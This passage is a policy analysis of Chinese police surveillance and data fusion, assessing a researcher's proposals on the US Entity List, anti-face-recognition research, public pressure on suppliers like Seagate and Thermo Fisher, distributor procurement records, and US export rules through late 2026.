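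Zheng, reporting for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, described an "increasingly airtight net" that makes it pointless for reporters to try to shake off police. NetAskari was more cautious, noting that the reporting function was unfinished, many other functions were simulated, and the software had grown unstable, as if nobody was maintaining it. NDTV's *How China's Surveillance Network Follows Foreigners Into Their Homes* noted that it is unclear whether police ever used the database. Zheng also wrote that algorithms are rapidly replacing manual surveillance, which has high error rates. The dashboard does not support that claim, because its risk levels were apparently placeholders.

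## What supplier and sanctions records mean for her policy proposals

A single surveillance project can use products from many companies. In the 2021 article, Peterson described a local Sharp Eyes project in Fujian with products from Yitu, Huawei and Hikvision. Yitu develops face-recognition software, Huawei makes network equipment and sells cloud computing, and Hikvision makes surveillance cameras. Peterson also named five US companies with links to Chinese surveillance. Intel and NVIDIA make processors, which can run face-recognition software. Cisco makes network equipment, and Seagate and Western Digital make hard drives, which can store the footage.

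Joining police records is not the main business of any of these companies. Police hire others to do it, such as Landasoft, which developed iTap, and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the contractor for the IJOP. *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System*, Haver's 2022 study for the security company Recorded Future, cites reports that police in Henan hired the software company Neusoft to build a province-wide system for tracking foreign journalists, foreign students and other "suspicious people".

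Peterson's main policy argument depends on a distinction between companies that supply data and companies that build fusion systems. She wrote that the "vast majority" of companies on the US Entity List do not specialise in data fusion and often provide services that feed into it, so US policy was "potentially overlooking a key area of Chinese surveillance systems". The distinction is blurred, however, because a face match already joins a picture to an identity record.

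### What the Entity List can do

The Entity List names foreign organisations that US exporters need a licence to supply with specified goods, software or technology. A committee chaired by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the list. BIS often starts by presuming it will refuse a licence, according to *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* (2025), a guide by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

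For some listed companies, including Huawei, the licence requirement also covers certain goods made abroad with US technology. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million after sensors and software produced by its German subsidiaries went to Huawei or its affiliates without US licences. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS blamed the violations partly on Bosch's small compliance team, which lacked the expertise to deal with the rule.

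Peterson was probably right about most listed companies, but BIS had not overlooked data fusion entirely. In October 2019 it listed Meiya Pico alongside Hikvision and Yitu. Meiya Pico makes neither cameras nor chips, but at least part of its business also supplies data. Tibet Watch's *A Long Shadow* describes its MFSocket app, which extracts data from people's phones. Xinjiang Lianhai Chuangzhi, the CETC subsidiary that supplied the IJOP, is a much better example of a fusion company. The Commerce Department added it to the list in July 2021, two months before Peterson's article came out. The article mentions only listings under the Trump administration, so it leaves out the one that best fits her proposal.

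It is harder to tell how many other builders of police data platforms BIS has listed. BIS (2024) counted 103 entities added on human rights grounds but did not break the total down by what the companies make. The total also includes police forces, since BIS listed 21 Chinese public security bodies in 2019 and 2020. BIS added 143 entities of all kinds in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026.

Adding every fusion company to the Entity List might achieve less than Peterson hoped. The list restricts a Chinese company's access to US technology but doesn't stop it from selling to Chinese police. The restriction hurts only if the company needs that technology and cannot easily replace it. Chinese programmers can write software that matches hotel registrations with police files, and it will run on many kinds of server.

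Haver's research suggests that US export controls once had more leverage over the hardware. Maintenance documents from police in the island province of Hainan describe an intelligence platform that compares people with lists of "key persons" and issues warnings. Police began the project in 2013 and now use the platform in every city and county there. In 2019 the platform included an IBM server. Hainan police also used IBM, Cisco and H3C equipment to control who could log in to their databases, and IBM and H3C equipment to exchange data with outside networks. H3C is a joint venture in which the US company Hewlett Packard Enterprise held 49%.

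These systems combine data or allow it to be shared, so US hardware was inside the fusion systems as well as in the equipment that feeds them. This supports Peterson's view that the US should look beyond cameras and face recognition. However, police had bought some of this hardware as early as 2010 and 2011, and Chinese companies now make servers and network switches too.

Peterson also suggested that BIS use journalists' and campaign groups' existing lists of companies involved in data fusion. This would be cheap, and outside researchers find companies that officials might miss. But a procurement notice often names the middleman that won the contract, so BIS would still have to find out who wrote the software.

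### Hiding a face

Peterson wanted the National Science Foundation and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, two US government research funders, to pay for ways to "thwart" data fusion. She mentioned computer vision systems that obscure people's faces, specialised clothing that interferes with recognition, adversarial examples (images altered so that a model misreads them) and data poisoning (altering the images used to train a model).

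The owner of a camera would normally have to install software that obscures faces, and Chinese police have no reason to do so. The software could protect people in countries whose laws require it, so it better fits the domestic reforms that Peterson recommended in 2020. Data poisoning works only if someone can alter the training images. People can alter photographs before posting them online, but they can't alter the identity-card photographs that the police already hold.

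Clothing and adversarial patterns are more promising because the person under surveillance can use them without anyone's permission. But Peterson overstated the effect of interfering before fusion when she argued that it would "prevent data fusion processes from accurately functioning". If Li, the traveller in the earlier example, had worn something that defeated the camera at the bus station, the WiFi sniffer there would still have recorded his phone at 14:02, and the hotel would still have registered his identity card. The police would lack only his picture and would still know when he arrived and where he was sleeping.

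Hiding a face helps much more when nothing else could identify the person. A protester who leaves their phone at home and never shows an identity card may stay anonymous if the cameras fail. This is difficult in Xinjiang, where checkpoints read identity cards and police treat it as suspicious when someone stops using a smartphone.

Fooling a face-recognition system can also harm other people. The software may find no match, but if it matches the image to a stranger, the police may question that person, and the false match may spread through other records, as it did in Li's case.

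Any such technique may also stop working as recognition improves. Peterson noted in her 2020 brief that the Chinese companies SenseTime and Hanwang had upgraded their software to identify people in masks. The state-owned company Potevio claimed to track pedestrians without relying on their faces. In 2024, BIS expected measures to avoid identification to become "less effective and less available as the technology matures". Research could slow this decline and might be worth funding for that reason, but it would not stop police from linking the records that remain.

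### Public pressure on US suppliers

In 2020 the State Department published guidance on what US companies should consider before exporting products that could be used for surveillance. Peterson called it exhaustive but pointed out it was not binding. She thought binding rules would be hard to impose, and that public pressure was "one of the most viable options" for reducing the most harmful exports.

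Thermo Fisher Scientific, a US maker of laboratory equipment, shows how this can fail. In early 2019, journalists found that authorities in Xinjiang were using its DNA equipment for mass surveillance, and in February, under pressure, the company said it would stop selling its equipment there. But Haver found that in September 2020, police in Ürümqi chose a local company to supply about $420,000 worth of Thermo Fisher reagent kits and other consumables. The kits came from Thermo Fisher's subsidiary in Shanghai and reached the police through the local company.

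Something similar happened with hard drives. After journalists reported that authorities in Xinjiang used Seagate and Western Digital drives for surveillance, both companies said in November 2019 that they complied with the law and were watching the region closely. Haver later examined purchase records from 1 January to 12 May 2022. Police bodies in Xinjiang appear to have bought at least 248 Seagate drives and 233 from Western Digital, and some of the buyers were on the Entity List.

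These records are good evidence that police could still get US-branded drives, but not that police depended on them. The records cover only 481 drives for a very large region, and Haver identified just 32 of the Seagate drives as surveillance models. The rest included ordinary computer drives and portable ones, which an office might use for almost anything.

Haver judged that many of the US technologies Chinese police buy are very likely outside US export controls, so companies can sell them without much government oversight. That supports Peterson's reason for turning to public pressure, since a company acting legally may still care about its reputation. But the Thermo Fisher case suggests that pressure on a manufacturer won't achieve much unless it also gets the manufacturer to control its distributors.

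### Domestic suppliers

Distributors matter even more in a larger, more recent set of records. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, a report for the Washington research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) studied surveillance purchases in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. C4ADS reviewed 346,298 government procurement records, according to Tatlow and Feng (2026) in the Newsweek article *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*.

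Kondi found that police are the main buyers and that projects rely largely on Chinese distributors, especially the country's three largest telecommunications companies. Manufacturers under US sanctions, such as Hikvision and Uniview, remain major suppliers. Kondi concluded that sanctions and export controls on named manufacturers affect less of the supply chain as China's own industry grows, though foreign companies are still part of it.

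The Entity List never prohibited Hikvision's sales, so their continuation doesn't prove that anyone evaded it. The sales show that losing easy access to US technology did not push Hikvision out of the Chinese police market. This isn't very surprising, since ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* reports that the cameras local authorities buy most often are networked models with 2 to 4 megapixels, which hardly require the most advanced chips. The records also can't show how Hikvision would have done without sanctions. Nearly half of the records come from Inner Mongolia, where they go back to December 2013, almost six years before BIS listed the company.

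Kondi recommends more tools aimed at distributors and end users. Like Peterson, Kondi wants the US to look beyond the makers of well-known devices. But Peterson wanted more attention to the companies that combine the data, whereas Kondi's records point to those that deliver and install the equipment.

Some telecommunications companies may do both. C4ADS (2026) reports that China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary operates at least four data centres in the region and has contracts with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation under US sanctions. Phone companies also hold the customer lists that link phones to names. C4ADS recommends adding China Telecom and its provincial subsidiaries to the Entity List. Listing them would be closer to what Peterson wanted than listing another camera maker, although it would again restrict only the company's US supplies.

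### Allies and reform at home

Peterson's 2020 brief relied less on sanctions. She first urged the US to reduce human rights harms by its own companies and institutions. She commended IBM for leaving the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft for temporarily halting sales to police, but thought much more was necessary. She also proposed talks with European and Asian governments, companies and civil society, partly to coordinate export controls. She wanted US representatives to propose alternatives to the face-recognition standards that Chinese companies were promoting at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

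The 2021 article kept the proposals for research funding and the list of companies, but dropped those for talks with allies and domestic reforms. Dropping the talks was a significant loss because Chinese police can buy from other countries. Haver found purchases from companies in Britain, Israel, Japan, Germany and elsewhere. Tatlow and Feng report that a Hong Kong subsidiary of the French company Thales received more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for supplying fingerprint and palm-print systems to the Hong Kong police. Pressure on US suppliers does not stop sales like these and may help those suppliers' foreign competitors.

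The brief also suggested that democracies might prohibit combining anonymised data with other personal data, because the combination can reveal who people are. Such a law wouldn't bind Chinese police, but it would restrict data fusion itself, which Peterson later said policymakers were neglecting. The article does not mention this proposal.

### US export rules in late 2026

The closest the US has come to Peterson's approach is a rule that BIS proposed in July 2024. It would have required a licence to send anything on the Commerce Control List, the US list of controlled goods and technology, to "foreign-security end users" in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The definition covered police at every level and private organisations that do police work such as monitoring, and it specifically mentioned "analytic and data centers". Sending controlled goods to a company that ran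 a police data platform could therefore have required a licence because of what the company did, even if BIS had never listed it by name.

The proposed licence requirement would have covered only goods on the Commerce Control List, and BIS expected fewer than 200 applications. It would also have applied only if exporters knew the goods were for a security end user, which is harder to know when they sell through distributors.

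The same proposal would have added face-recognition systems for mass surveillance to the crime-control section of the list, which already covers fingerprint-retrieval systems and lie detectors. It would have exempted software that only detects people or unlocks a phone. Half of the 22 comments BIS received in an earlier consultation favored controls based on the user or the use over controls on particular items, because the same product can have many harmless purposes.

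BIS has not put the rule into force, and has probably abandoned it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's summary of the Commerce Department's 2025 agenda, lists a withdrawn proposal on items controlled for crime-control reasons. The description is too short to confirm that this is the 2024 proposal. The same firm's summary of the 2026 agenda, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, still lists a planned rule on military and intelligence users but none on police.

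BIS considers human rights when it reviews licence applications. Until October 2020 this policy applied only to crime-control items, and it now covers items controlled for any other reason as well. But the review happens only if the exporter needs a licence.

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed entities, which would have made it harder for listed companies to buy through subsidiaries. The rule could matter for data fusion because a large contractor can assign a police platform to a subsidiary that BIS has never listed. BIS (2025) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, during trade negotiations with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

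Recent changes to US controls have focused on advanced chips, and not all of them have tightened the rules. In January 2026 the US government began to consider applications to export some advanced chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. In November it added licence requirements for advanced chips in data centres that give Chinese companies significant computing power remotely, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

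Police surveillance can often run on less powerful chips. C4ADS found a 2024 contract for a vocational school run by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps. It specified US processors and graphics cards for a system to track students' movements, meals and curfew compliance. The chips were below the threshold for US controls on AI chips.
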